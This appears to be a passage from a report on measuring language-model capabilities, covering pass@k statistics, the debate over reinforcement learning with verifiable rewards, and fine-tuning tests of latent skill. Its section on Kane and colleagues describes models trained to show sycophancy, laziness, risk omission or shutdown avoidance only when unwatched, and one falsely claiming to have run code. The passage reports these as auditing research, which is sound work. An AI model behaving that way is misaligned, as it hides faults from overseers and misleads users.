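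*Position* also describes cognitive diagnostic models, which address the objection that a single difficulty score can hide different skills. These models list the skills each question needs, such as addition and subtraction for 3 + 4 − 1. They also allow for slips by test-takers who have the skills and correct guesses by those who lack them. But someone still has to work out which skills a question needs, and if they do this by studying the task, the defenders are doing roughly what Voudouris and colleagues recommend.

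A harder problem for both sides is that a model's errors aren't random. *Position* therefore adds a term for the effect of a question's wording and assumes that this effect averages to zero over all natural wordings. On that assumption, a model's capability is its average performance over those wordings, which a benchmark with one wording per question can't estimate. Elicitation, by contrast, is a search for the best wording. If a model decodes 30 of 100 messages on average over ordinary prompts and 62 with the best one, the two numbers measure different things, so neither is a mistaken estimate of the other.

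Voudouris and colleagues criticise adversarial prompting, the search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour, because it samples only a few contrived situations and so can't show how inclined a system is to behave badly. The criticism is fair when the claim is about inclination. But someone who claims only that an attacker could get a model to write malicious software needs just one method that works.

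### A procedure for fixing the test in advance

The bounded claim about the cipher specified a success rate, the permitted methods and a budget. Four more precautions keep the tester from changing the claim's meaning after the test.

1. Fix the conditions and the stopping rule before the first run, and give a dated copy to someone who doubts the claim. For the cipher, the budget of 200 prompts can serve as the stopping rule. A tester who stops at the first success but otherwise keeps going will never record a failure.

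2. Describe the conditions without referring to success. "Up to 20 solved messages and 2,000 tokens of reply" is acceptable, but "a prompt that engages the model's full ability" is not. List the faults that make a run invalid, such as a reply that reaches the length limit, and check every run for them. Checking only the failures would raise the score, because the tester would discard bad luck and keep good luck.

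3. Predict a result that you haven't seen, and choose one that other explanations wouldn't lead you to expect. If the model really can learn the cipher's method from worked examples, it should do about as well when the tester changes the key and supplies new examples that use it. A model that had memorised the old key would not.

4. State what would make you withdraw the claim. For the cipher, it could be that the best prompt misses the stated success rate. The new key could have its own threshold, below which the tester gives up the claim that the model learned the method, even if it passed with the old key. A tester who thinks of a better prompt after a failure can make a new claim, but has to test it on messages that played no part in suggesting it.

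## Judging success that appears only in many attempts

The bounded claim about the cipher required the best prompt to decode at least 90 of 100 messages in a single run. Many testers use a weaker standard, counting a problem as solved if any of dozens or even thousands of samples is correct.

With the plain prompt, the model in the cipher example decoded 5 of 100 messages on one attempt each. It might decode the same 5 messages every time and never the other 95, or it might have a 5 per cent chance of decoding any message on each attempt. If the tester draws 256 samples per message, the number of messages decoded at least once will stay at 5 in the first case and almost certainly reach 100 in the second.

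### How pass@k works

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If each sample has a probability p of being correct, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For a benchmark, testers work this out for each problem and take the average. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy on a single attempt.

Testers don't know p, so they estimate pass@k from n samples, of which c are correct. Putting c/n in place of p gives a result that is too low on average. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, gives the standard unbiased estimator:

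estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct sample. If a tester draws 10 samples for one message and 2 are correct, 56 of the 252 ways to choose 5 samples include neither correct one. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or about 78 per cent, whereas putting 0.2 into the first formula gives 67 per cent. For the estimator, n must be at least k, and it works better when n is much larger. If n equals k, the estimate for each problem is 1 if any sample succeeded and 0 if none did.

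### How little one success shows

A model that solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts has about a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256). On a multiple-choice question with four options, a program that picks at random has a pass@16 of about 99 per cent. A high pass@k can therefore come from a skill the model rarely shows or from no skill at all. Since a capability is something a model can do reliably, one correct sample among many is not enough to show it.

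Harding and Sharadin's imagined program UNIFORM, which outputs random tokens, is the limiting case. Pass@k approaches 100 per cent as k grows, provided p, the chance of success on a single attempt, is above zero. With unlimited samples, UNIFORM would therefore solve every problem that has a written answer.

In practice k is finite, and how far this prevents success by chance depends on the length of the answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, UNIFORM has one chance in 10^500 of writing a particular 100-token solution, so a thousand samples would make no practical difference. Short answers are much easier to guess. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. The model reached 100 per cent at 8,192 samples, but guessing evenly among the 30 values would reach 99.98 per cent at 256.

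### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

Much of the debate about pass@k concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker marks the model's final answers. RLVR often sharply raises accuracy on a single attempt, but researchers disagree about whether it adds reasoning ability or only makes the model more likely to produce solutions it already could. They are disagreeing about whether the prior-presence assumption holds for RLVR.

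Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR. They tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, on six mathematics benchmarks, from school word problems to competition questions. They also tested other models on programming and on mathematics with images. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark of undergraduate-level problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 per cent ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent on one attempt, while pass@256 fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce,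 but narrows the range of problems they can solve.

They anticipated the objection from UNIFORM and replied that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 samples, far fewer than random tokens would need. They also checked for lucky answers by reading the reasoning on problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of its attempts. On GSM8K, which consists of school word problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, an American school competition, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, excluding one ambiguous case. Luck is even less likely in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

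Their measure can also detect an increase in ability. When developers trained a model on worked solutions written by a stronger model, a method called distillation, its pass@k was well above the base model's at every k. So not all further training produces the pattern they found with RLVR.

### Longer training

One reply is that the training was too short. In ProRL (2025), Liu and colleagues trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues summarise the argument that earlier experiments may have covered only one subject and stopped before the model had explored much.

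Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had also worked on ProRL, tested this on the ProRL models in *The Invisible Leash*. They compared the models question by question, because an average can stay the same while the set of solved questions changes. Of 3,404 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never solved in the samples drawn, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Most of the 48 were outside mathematics.

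The effects of training differed between puzzles. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL was right 96 per cent of the time on one attempt and the starting model 12 per cent, but both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, ProRL scored 28 per cent on one attempt and the starting model 4 per cent, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30 per cent and the starting model 40 per cent. On three other kinds of puzzle, an earlier ProRL model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested. Longer training can therefore extend what a model solves on some tasks, even though these models lost more questions than they gained overall.

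### Scoring the reasoning and discounting guesses

Wen and colleagues argue that pass@k gives base models too much credit, because they often reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a sample only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning written out before it, are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR, and used another language model to check the reasoning several times. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. The trained model's advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva.

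These results are hard to reconcile with the hand checks by Yue and colleagues, which found sound reasoning behind most of the base model's rare successes. The hand checks covered few problems, but the larger study relied on a judge that the researchers themselves call fallible. Scoring the reasoning excludes correct answers reached by luck, but a model that reasons correctly once in a thousand attempts will still approach 100 per cent if it gets enough attempts.

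Wen and colleagues also argue mathematically that rewarding only final answers can improve reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, rewarding right answers will, on average, reward sound reasoning. But the model must already produce some sound reasoning, so this argument is compatible with the view that RLVR only makes existing solutions more frequent.

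Dragoi and colleagues instead build the required reliability into their measure, Cover@τ, which is the share of problems on which at least a proportion τ of samples is correct. For example, Cover@0.8 counts only problems that the model gets right at least 80 per cent of the time. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k − 1). At k = 256, about 92 per cent of that weight falls on values of τ below 0.01. Pass@256 therefore mostly measures whether a model ever solves a problem and gives very little information about how often it does.

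The choice of τ can change which model looks best. On a set of integration problems, the training method GRPO scored 66 per cent and another method, PPO, scored 60 per cent at τ = 0.2, but at τ = 0.8 GRPO scored 49 per cent and PPO 56 per cent. On five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, the untrained model's coverage fell from 14.9 to 1.1 per cent as τ rose from 0.2 to 0.8, while the GRPO-trained model's coverage fell from 22.7 to 12.0 per cent.

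### Problems the base model had never solved

Some of the strongest evidence that RLVR can add to a model's abilities comes from Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by RLVR and tracked 265 problems from other benchmarks that the model had failed in all 256 samples before training. After two passes through the training data, it solved 70 of them at least once.

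But zero successes in 256 samples doesn't mean a success rate of zero, so some of the 70 may have been due to chance. If a problem's success rate hasn't changed, a single success is equally likely to fall in the earlier or the later batch of samples, so the probability that five successes all fall in the later batch is about 3 per cent. Only 3 of the 70 problems had five or more successes, and because 265 problems were tested, chance might account for some of those too. Drawing another 256 samples from the original model would show how many of the 265 it could solve without training.

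The evidence of loss is stronger. By the end of training, the model solved 38 of the 265 problems but failed on 152 of the 711 it had originally solved, including 32 it had originally solved at least five times.

Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to how RLVR uses its samples. Training typically draws eight samples per problem. If one of the eight is right, the estimated pass@256 is already almost 100 per cent, so more training on that problem can hardly raise it but can make the model's solutions less varied. A fall in the overall pass@256 may therefore hide new successes. To test this, they trained only on problems with no success in eight samples, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on two harder benchmarks. Because there were no correct solutions to reward, this training only made wrong ones less likely. The base model may still have been able to solve many of these problems,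 because a problem it solves 5 per cent of the time has a 66 per cent chance of producing no success in eight samples.

Other papers support each side. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in training and clear by the end, and takes this as evidence of new abilities. On the other side, Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked a model with one billion weights as it trained on GSM8K. Accuracy on one attempt rose from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent, and pass@256 rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent. They take the high pass@256 as proof that the model already had the knowledge it needed. By the standard of Yue and colleagues, however, the rise in pass@256 would count as a small expansion.

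| Test | Source | One attempt, before → after | Many attempts, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, trained with GRPO | Chen and colleagues | 64.5% → 77.5% | 96.2% → 93.0% (k = 256) |
| AIME 2025, trained with GRPO | Chen and colleagues | 7.4% → 10.8% | 53.3% → 46.7% (k = 256) |
| AIME 2025, training focused on problems with few or no successes | Chen and colleagues | 7.4% → 9.9% | 53.3% → 63.3% (k = 256) |
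| GSM8K | Bangera and Gupta | 58.0% → 61.3% | 94.5% → 96.9% (k = 256) |
| Hard graph colouring | Wu and colleagues | 12% → 96% | 100% → 100% (k = 2,048) |
| Leg counting | Wu and colleagues | 4% → 28% | 40% → 30% (k = 1,024) |

AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the rise from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent is three more problems solved, and it comes from a single training run. On the other three benchmarks, the focused training raised pass@256 by at most 0.4 points.

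### Which part of the dispute evidence can settle

Experiments can measure how training changes a model's success rate on each problem, but whether a given rate is high enough to say that the model "can" solve the problem depends on the standard used. Even a tester who knew the true success rates before and after training would still have to choose a standard.

| Success rate, before → after | If a pass@256 of 90% is enough | If at least half of all samples must be correct |
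|---|---|---|
| 2% → 90% | The model could already solve it | Training added the ability |
| 3% → 0% | Training removed the ability | The model could never solve it |
| 0% → 60% | Training added the ability | Training added the ability |

People who disagree about the problem that went from 2 to 90 per cent may agree on every measurement. More samples won't settle their disagreement, because they mean different things by "can". The rise from 0 to 60 per cent on the other problem counts as a gain by either standard, so it is more useful to measure how many problems show a rise like that. There seem to be some, but not many, in the models studied so far. Most of those models are small by current standards, and Chen and colleagues say their own result may not hold for larger ones.

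*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a middle position, that RLVR lets a model solve new problems by making its existing skills more reliable. Suppose a solution requires 20 correct steps, and the model gets each one right 60 per cent of the time. It will complete the solution about once in 27,000 attempts, so its pass@256 is below 1 per cent. If training raises the per-step rate to 95 per cent, the model will complete the solution more than a third of the time. It has learned no new kind of step, but can now solve a problem it almost never solved before. Anyone who claims that training "only" made existing skills more reliable should therefore specify whether they mean the steps or the whole solution.

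### When every attempt has to succeed

Some uses depend on the chance that all k attempts are correct, whereas pass@k is the chance that at least one is. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this stricter standard in 18 models. They used 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and grouped them into families of four close variants.

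The best five models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try, and all five scored 100 per cent when one success in four tries was enough. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 86 per cent. Some drop is unavoidable, because a model that is right 97 per cent of the time will get four independent tries all right only about 89 per cent of the time. The weakest model's lenient and strict scores differed by 80 points.

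Kelly and colleagues chose starting questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the results don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. The lenient score can also overstate what the weaker models can do. Someone guessing the number of mugs at random from one to six would be right at least once in four tries about half the time.

### What to report

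A tester who draws many samples should report each problem's success rate per sample, or at least the spread of those rates. An average of 5 per cent could come from a model that always decodes the same 5 per cent of messages, or from one that occasionally decodes any message. The tester should also report pass@k at several values of k. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* uses 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, because training can raise accuracy on one attempt while lowering pass@256. The report should also give the sampling settings, which affect how varied the samples are.

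A model's pass@k curve should be compared with the curve that guessing would produce. Suppose a model has a 30 per cent chance of answering each question correctly on a four-option test. Its pass@16 is 99.7 per cent, barely above the 99.0 per cent expected from guessing. A model with a 5 per cent chance of decoding each cipher message has a pass@16 of only 56 per cent, but this is much better evidence of skill because guessing would decode almost none of the messages.

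Finally, the tester should state whether anyone using the model could tell which sample was correct. An attacker can run a program that exploits a software flaw to see whether it works, so one success in 256 may be enough, unless the failed attempts raise an alarm. A novice with 256 different sets of laboratory instructions may be unable to tell which is right. Choosing the most common answer helps only if that answer is correct, which is unlikely at a success rate of 1 per cent. If there is a checker, the tester should attribute the result to the model and checker together. With the cipher, a user can partly check an answer by reading it, since a wrong decoding will usually be gibberish.

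## Telling whether fine-tuning revealed a capability or taught it

Unlike drawing many samples, fine-tuning changes the weights, so a later success could come entirely from the training. The cipher model got 97 messages right after training on 1,000 solved ones, and a network can learn a lot from 1,000 examples. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) reports training networks to reproduce sequences of random tokens, which pre-training could not have taught. The training worked about as well on a network with random weights as on a pre-trained one, once it could also adjust the scale of the network's outputs.

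Success after fine-tuning is therefore good evidence of an earlier capability only if the training supplied less information than the task requires. Occasionally a tester can calculate how much the task requires. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has about 4 × 10^26 possible keys, so specifying one takes about 88 bits. (A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.) If a model decodes whole messages after training on labels that supplied only 10 bits, it didn't get the key from those labels. Either it already knew the key or it worked out the key from the enciphered messages, which means it could already break this kind of cipher.

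Few tasks have such a clear minimum, but testers can check more roughly by removing the correct labels. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes fine-tuning models on labels the models had generated themselves. With about 2,000 examples, this gave 91 to 99 per cent of the improvement that correct labels gave. With about 30,000, correct labels had a considerably larger advantage. The post concludes that larger training runs probably teach the model something new.

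### Counting the bits in the labels

Donoway and colleagues propose a more exact measure, called excess description length (EDL). It relies on a link between prediction and compression. A model that gives the correct label probability p can encode that label in −log₂ p bits. If the model assigns equal probability to four answers, encoding the correct one takes 2 bits. If it assigns the correct answer a probability of 87 per cent, encoding it takes 0.2 bits. This number of bits is also the loss, the measure of error that training normally reduces.

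To explain EDL, Donoway and colleagues imagine that Alice has trained a model and wants to give Bob a copy without sending him billions of weights. Both start with the same original model, training algorithm and training inputs, but only Alice has the labels.

1. Alice encodes the first label using the current model's prediction, and sends it to Bob.
2. Both train their copies on that example, so the copies remain identical.
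3. They repeat this for every other label, always encoding a label before training on it.

Bob ends up with Alice's trained model, so the labels can't have contributed more than the total number of bits she sent. Some of those bits describe details that even the trained model can't predict. EDL leaves these out by subtracting what the same number of new labels would cost under the final model:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

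Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the final model's average loss on unseen test examples. A tester can calculate EDL from ordinary training records. Surplus description length, an earlier measure, subtracts the best loss any model of that type could reach, which testers usually don't know.

Suppose two models each train on 100 four-option questions about a cipher. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits, and end at 0.2 bits. The first model's loss stays at 2 bits for five examples and then drops to 0.2. Alice sends 5 × 2 + 95 × 0.2 = 29 bits, and subtracting 100 × 0.2 = 20 gives an EDL of 9 bits. The second model's loss falls steadily, by 0.018 bits per example. Alice sends about 111 bits, so the EDL is about 91. The models' scores match both before and after training, but the second model learned about ten times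 as much from the labels.

The difference is also visible if the tester repeats the training with fewer examples:

| Training examples | Sudden drop: EDL | Sudden drop: EDL per example | Steady decline: EDL | Steady decline: EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 bits | 1.8 | 0.3 bits | 0.05 |
| 10 | 9 bits | 0.9 | 1 bit | 0.1 |
| 50 | 9 bits | 0.18 | 23 bits | 0.46 |
| 100 | 9 bits | 0.09 | 91 bits | 0.91 |

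Donoway and colleagues associate eliciting a capability with EDL that is small relative to the improvement, and with EDL per example that falls as the dataset grows. When training teaches a new skill, EDL is large relative to the improvement, and EDL per example may rise for a while before it falls.

### What raises and lowers the measure

Donoway and colleagues work through several simplified cases to show what EDL responds to. If the labels are random, EDL should be zero. With four equally likely labels, for example, each label takes 2 bits to encode both during and after training, however much the model trains. Memorising the training labels doesn't help the model predict new ones. It may even make the model overconfident and worse on new examples, which would make EDL negative. EDL therefore counts only what carries over to new examples, not the memorisation that Tan and colleagues measured.

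In another case, a model might answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and a single example can show which kind of answer the tester wants. If a model is choosing among eight rules and each yes-or-no label rules out half of those left, three labels are enough. Finding one key among 4 × 10^26 this way would take about 88 labels. Fine-tuning can therefore work with very few examples if the model already treats the right rule as one of a few likely candidates. It is reasonable to call a capability "latent" when this condition holds.

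Donoway and colleagues also argue that a single yes-or-no label can carry many bits about the rule, which is true when the label is surprising. If only one of 1,024 equally likely rules predicts "yes", a "yes" identifies that rule and takes 10 bits to send. But such labels are rare, and on average a yes-or-no label can't carry more than one bit about the rule. A tester who sees a large improvement after five ordinary labels can still conclude that the model already had most of what it needed.

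Other tasks have many parts that the model must learn separately. If a cipher replaces each of 26 letters with an unrelated symbol, and each example reveals the symbol for one random letter, the model needs about 100 examples on average to see all 26. Until then, unseen letters keep its test loss high. EDL per example grows as the model gets close to seeing every letter, then shrinks once new examples mostly repeat old ones, so a temporary rise in EDL per example suggests that fine-tuning taught the capability.

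EDL can also be small because the new skill is rarely needed. Suppose 5 per cent of the messages contain numerals, and training teaches a rule that lowers the loss by 1 bit on each of those. The average test loss falls by only 0.05 bits per message. A tester who averages over all the messages could easily miss the new skill, so it is better to measure EDL on a test set of messages that require it.

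Learning the answer format is a more common source of confusion. Suppose every answer must begin with a set phrase, and the model learns it after three examples. If the phrase takes 12 bits to encode in each of those examples, it adds 36 bits to EDL, four times the 9 bits for the answers themselves in the sudden-drop example. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the words that give the answer, or converting all outputs to a standard form first.

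They also summarise experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories families. When they shuffled the labels, EDL fell almost to zero. In the most informative experiment, they first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, and then measured EDL on the target task. The pattern changed from teaching to eliciting, and the information needed fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. The experimenters knew that this model had the related skill before the measured training began, because they had taught it. Testers rarely know this about a skill a model may have picked up in pre-training.

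### Training a handful of weights

Another approach is to limit how much the training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, an earlier paper led by Elizabeth Donoway, reports experiments in which researchers trained only a few randomly chosen parameters (numbers that training can adjust, such as weights). Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent. The results were similar across tasks, model sizes and model families.

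The paper reports that a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, fits the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered. If the horizontal axis is the logarithm of the number of parameters, the curve has this form:

R(k) = 1 / (1 + (k₀ / k)^s)

R is the share of the gap recovered, k is the number of trained parameters, k₀ is the number that recovers half the gap, and s sets how steep the curve is. For example, a curve that reaches 50 per cent at 100 parameters and 95 per cent at 10,000 has an s of about 0.64. The same curve reaches 19 per cent at 10 parameters and 81 per cent at 1,000. Learning a new skill might also produce an S-shaped curve, so the shape matters less than how few parameters it takes to recover half the gap.

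A hundred parameters stored as 32-bit numbers can hold at most 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes, and in practice they probably hold far less. Tan and colleagues measured how much a LoRA adapter can memorise. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the computation needed for fine-tuning by freezing the model's own weights and training small added matrices, known as an adapter. They trained adapters on sequences of 64 random tokens, with 704 bits per sequence, and calculated how many bits each adapter saved in encoding them. The adapters stored 2 to 3.4 bits per parameter, compared with 3.95 for fine-tuning all the weights of a small model. At that rate, 100 parameters would hold 200 to 340 bits, about as much as 40 characters of ordinary text. These adapters had at least 12,000 parameters, so the rate may not apply to only 100.

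It also matters that the researchers chose the parameters at random, because a choice of 100 parameters out of 10 billion could itself carry about 2,800 bits. If a tester searched for the 100 that worked best, the search could supply more information about the task than the trained values did.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reduced the number even further. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, with an adapter of 13 parameters (26 bytes). Accuracy rose from 76 to 91 per cent, and with 120 parameters it reached 95. Instructions for solving word problems could not fit into 26 bytes, so nearly all of the skill must have come from the original model.

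It is less clear how much the 26 bytes added. Another table in the same paper uses a baseline from other researchers' work, in which the model already scores 88.2 per cent on GSM8K before fine-tuning, and training 13 parameters raises this only to 91.8. Much of the gain from 76 to 91 may therefore have come from something as simple as how the model presents its answers. The improvement on harder problems is more difficult to explain this way. Average accuracy across six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent with 13 parameters, and to 55.2 with full fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pre-training. If so, the training may partly have brought out remembered solutions, which would also have been in the model beforehand but are a different capability from reasoning.

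The superficial alignment hypothesis is that a language model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) puts prompts, training data and adapters on a single scale by measuring the length of the shortest program that gets a given model to a given score. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or a finished adapter, and its length includes all of these but not the model itself. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought Olmo3-32B, an open model, to 72.2 per cent on GSM8K. For English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised a smaller Olmo3 model from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality.

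They also applied their methods to a version of the smaller model with random weights. Its best score on GSM8K was 1.1 per cent, compared with 67.6 per cent after pre-training. This control shows that the programs didn't supply the skill by themselves, but not how much of it the pre-trained model already had. A random network also lacks English, and a model can't learn to solve word problems from a short program if it can't read them. A more informative control would be a model that reads well but has never seen any mathematics.

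### Why reinforcement learning needs fewer parameters

The result with 13 parameters depended heavily on the training method. When Morris and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, 13 parameters raised accuracy from 76 to only 83 per cent, and 120 parameters raised it to 84. They suggest that supervised training makes a model learn every word of the solutions, including incidental style, and that this uses up the adapter's capacity. In reinforcement learning, the only feedback is whether each solution was right, which is at most one bit per solution.

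Tan and colleagues found evidence for this explanation by hiding secret numbers in some of the training answers. The supervised adapter stored 92 per cent of the information in the two-digit secrets, while the adapter trained by reinforcement learning stored none. During reinforcement learning the model rarely or never produced a secret, so it was never rewarded for one. At the same accuracy on three-digit addition, supervised training stored about three times as much information specific to the training examples as reinforcement learning did.

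Success with reinforcement learning and a tiny adapter is stronger evidence of an existing capability than success with supervised training and a large adapter, because the model could learn less from the training. But reinforcement learning can miss a skill that the model never shows unprompted, even if a few worked examples would have brought it out.

### Looking for hidden behaviours with partial training

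In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), Kane, Jiao and colleagues use a similar idea to find behaviours that a model shows only in unusual situations. They fine-tune the model on examples of the suspected behaviour, but update only a random fraction of the trainable parameters. If the model already tends to behave that way, a small fraction should be enough to make the behaviour common. The method doesn't work if the fraction is so small that no model learns anything, or so large that every model learns the behaviour. The useful range in their experiments was mostly between 3 and 25 per cent.

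Kane and colleagues typically train for 100 steps, and every 10 steps another language model scores how strongly the trained model's answers to new prompts show the behaviour. They divide this score by the score from training all the parameters in the same way. A result of 1 means that the partial training was as effective as full training. The result means little alone, because some behaviours are easier to learn than others. They therefore repeat the training on control models believed not to have the behaviour, or train the same model on control behaviours it is not believed to have.

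For their first experiments they built five models from Qwen3-8B, each with a different bad habit:

- **Sycophancy:** accepting flawed reasoning from the user
- **Risk omission:** failing to mention obvious dangers
- **Laziness:** stopping partway through a list of tasks
- **Shutdown avoidance:** arguing against its own shutdown
- **Impulsivity:** recommending quick fixes that do harm later

Each of the five models showed its habit only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review its answers. Each had a control model trained on the same user messages but always with good answers. Ten standard attacks, such as writing the beginning of the model's reply for it, brought out the habits no more often in the five models than in the controls. Training only some of the parameters distinguished every model from its control, and usually worked best with 3 to 10 per cent of them.

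Kane and colleagues then tried to identify each model's habit without a control model, by training all five models on all five behaviours. With 5 per cent of the parameters, four of the models learned their own habit almost as fully as with complete training, and learned the others less well. None of the models learned laziness well, including the one built to be lazy, so the test gave a false negative for that model. Kane and colleagues suspect that the lazy examples were hard to learn from with so few parameters because they were unfinished lists, whereas the other four habits appeared in ordinary prose.

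They also tested models from AuditBench, a collection that other researchers built from Qwen3-14B. They used training examples that were related to each model's hidden behaviour but not identical to it. For instance, they trained a model that is sceptical of AI regulation on answers that dismissed companies' internal safety checks. The method distinguished all seven models from the original Qwen3-14B, most clearly with 10 to 20 per cent of the parameters. However, they had chosen these seven from thirteen because these models showed their behaviour clearly when prompted in the right way. The six they left out included models trained to flatter users, promote themselves or subtly favour Russian interests, so the results don't show how well the method works on less obvious behaviours.

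Purpose-built models may be unusually easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow topic biases a model's internal activity in ways that reveal the topic, even when the model processes unrelated text. The results on two ordinary open-weight models are therefore more persuasive.

Google's Gemma3-27b-it tends to express apparent distress after several rounds of a difficult conversation, while two models of similar size don't. Gemma needed 15 to 25 per cent of the adapter's parameters to show as much distress as it did after full training, and the other two models couldn't match their own fully trained levels with that many. As controls, Kane and colleagues also trained Gemma to answer in Greek and to mention birds constantly. With 5 per cent of the parameters, Gemma reached 0.89 of its fully trained score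 for distress and 0.00 for both controls. But its distress score was already 15 out of 100 before any training, compared with 39 after full training, so the untrained model would have reached 0.38. Measured from that starting score, the partial training produced about 0.83 of the gain, which is still far more than for the controls.

The comparison for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B doesn't have this problem, because the model scored at most 1 out of 100 on all three behaviours beforehand. An earlier automated search had found prompts that made it falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at the user or recommend hard drugs, after roughly a million attempts for each of those two. Kane and colleagues trained the model on all three behaviours. With 5 per cent of the parameters, the result was 0.64 for false claims about running code and 0.00 for the other two. Lashing out first appeared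 at 10 per cent and recommending drugs at 15.

Other differences between the behaviours could still explain part of this. Developers train models specifically not to abuse users or encourage drug use, which may have made those two behaviours harder to teach. Claude Haiku 4.5 also wrote the training examples for the false claims about code, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the other two sets. A closer control would be another kind of false claim that the model doesn't make, with examples written by the same language model.

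All these experiments concern propensity rather than skill. Any of these models can write an angry sentence or claim to have run a program, and Kane and colleagues wanted to know which of them tend to do so. A high result doesn't show that a model could decode a cipher or design a weapon. To use the method to test for a skill, a tester would have to show that the method can distinguish models that already have the skill from models that would have to learn it.

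Kane and colleagues list further limits. They don't know how often the method misses hidden behaviours or reports ones that aren't there, and they haven't compared it with other methods in a realistic audit. To use it, the auditor has to suspect a particular behaviour and have examples of it. Even a correct result doesn't show which situations trigger the behaviour.

### What can make these measurements misleading

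EDL and parameter counts depend on both the model and the training method. Donoway and colleagues point out that a higher learning rate, which makes each update larger, can change both the loss during training and the final loss. EDL also depends on the number of passes through the data, because the first part of the formula counts only the first pass, while the final test loss is measured after all of them. Extra passes that lower the test loss therefore increase EDL, even though the model has seen no new labels.

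How much information fine-tuning can add also depends on which layers are trained. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, adapters on the layers that process each token separately stored 51 per cent more information than adapters of the same size on the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, they stored about four times as much. Two testers could therefore each train 40,000 parameters but let training supply very different amounts of information.

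Because of this dependence, a small requirement is better evidence than a large one. Success with 300 bits of training shows that 300 bits were enough, whatever the method, but if the tester needed 300,000, a better method might have needed far fewer. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make the same point about program length. No procedure can find the shortest program in every case, so any measured length is only an upper limit. A tester who concludes from a large requirement that the skill was absent has to make the detection assumption about the training method.

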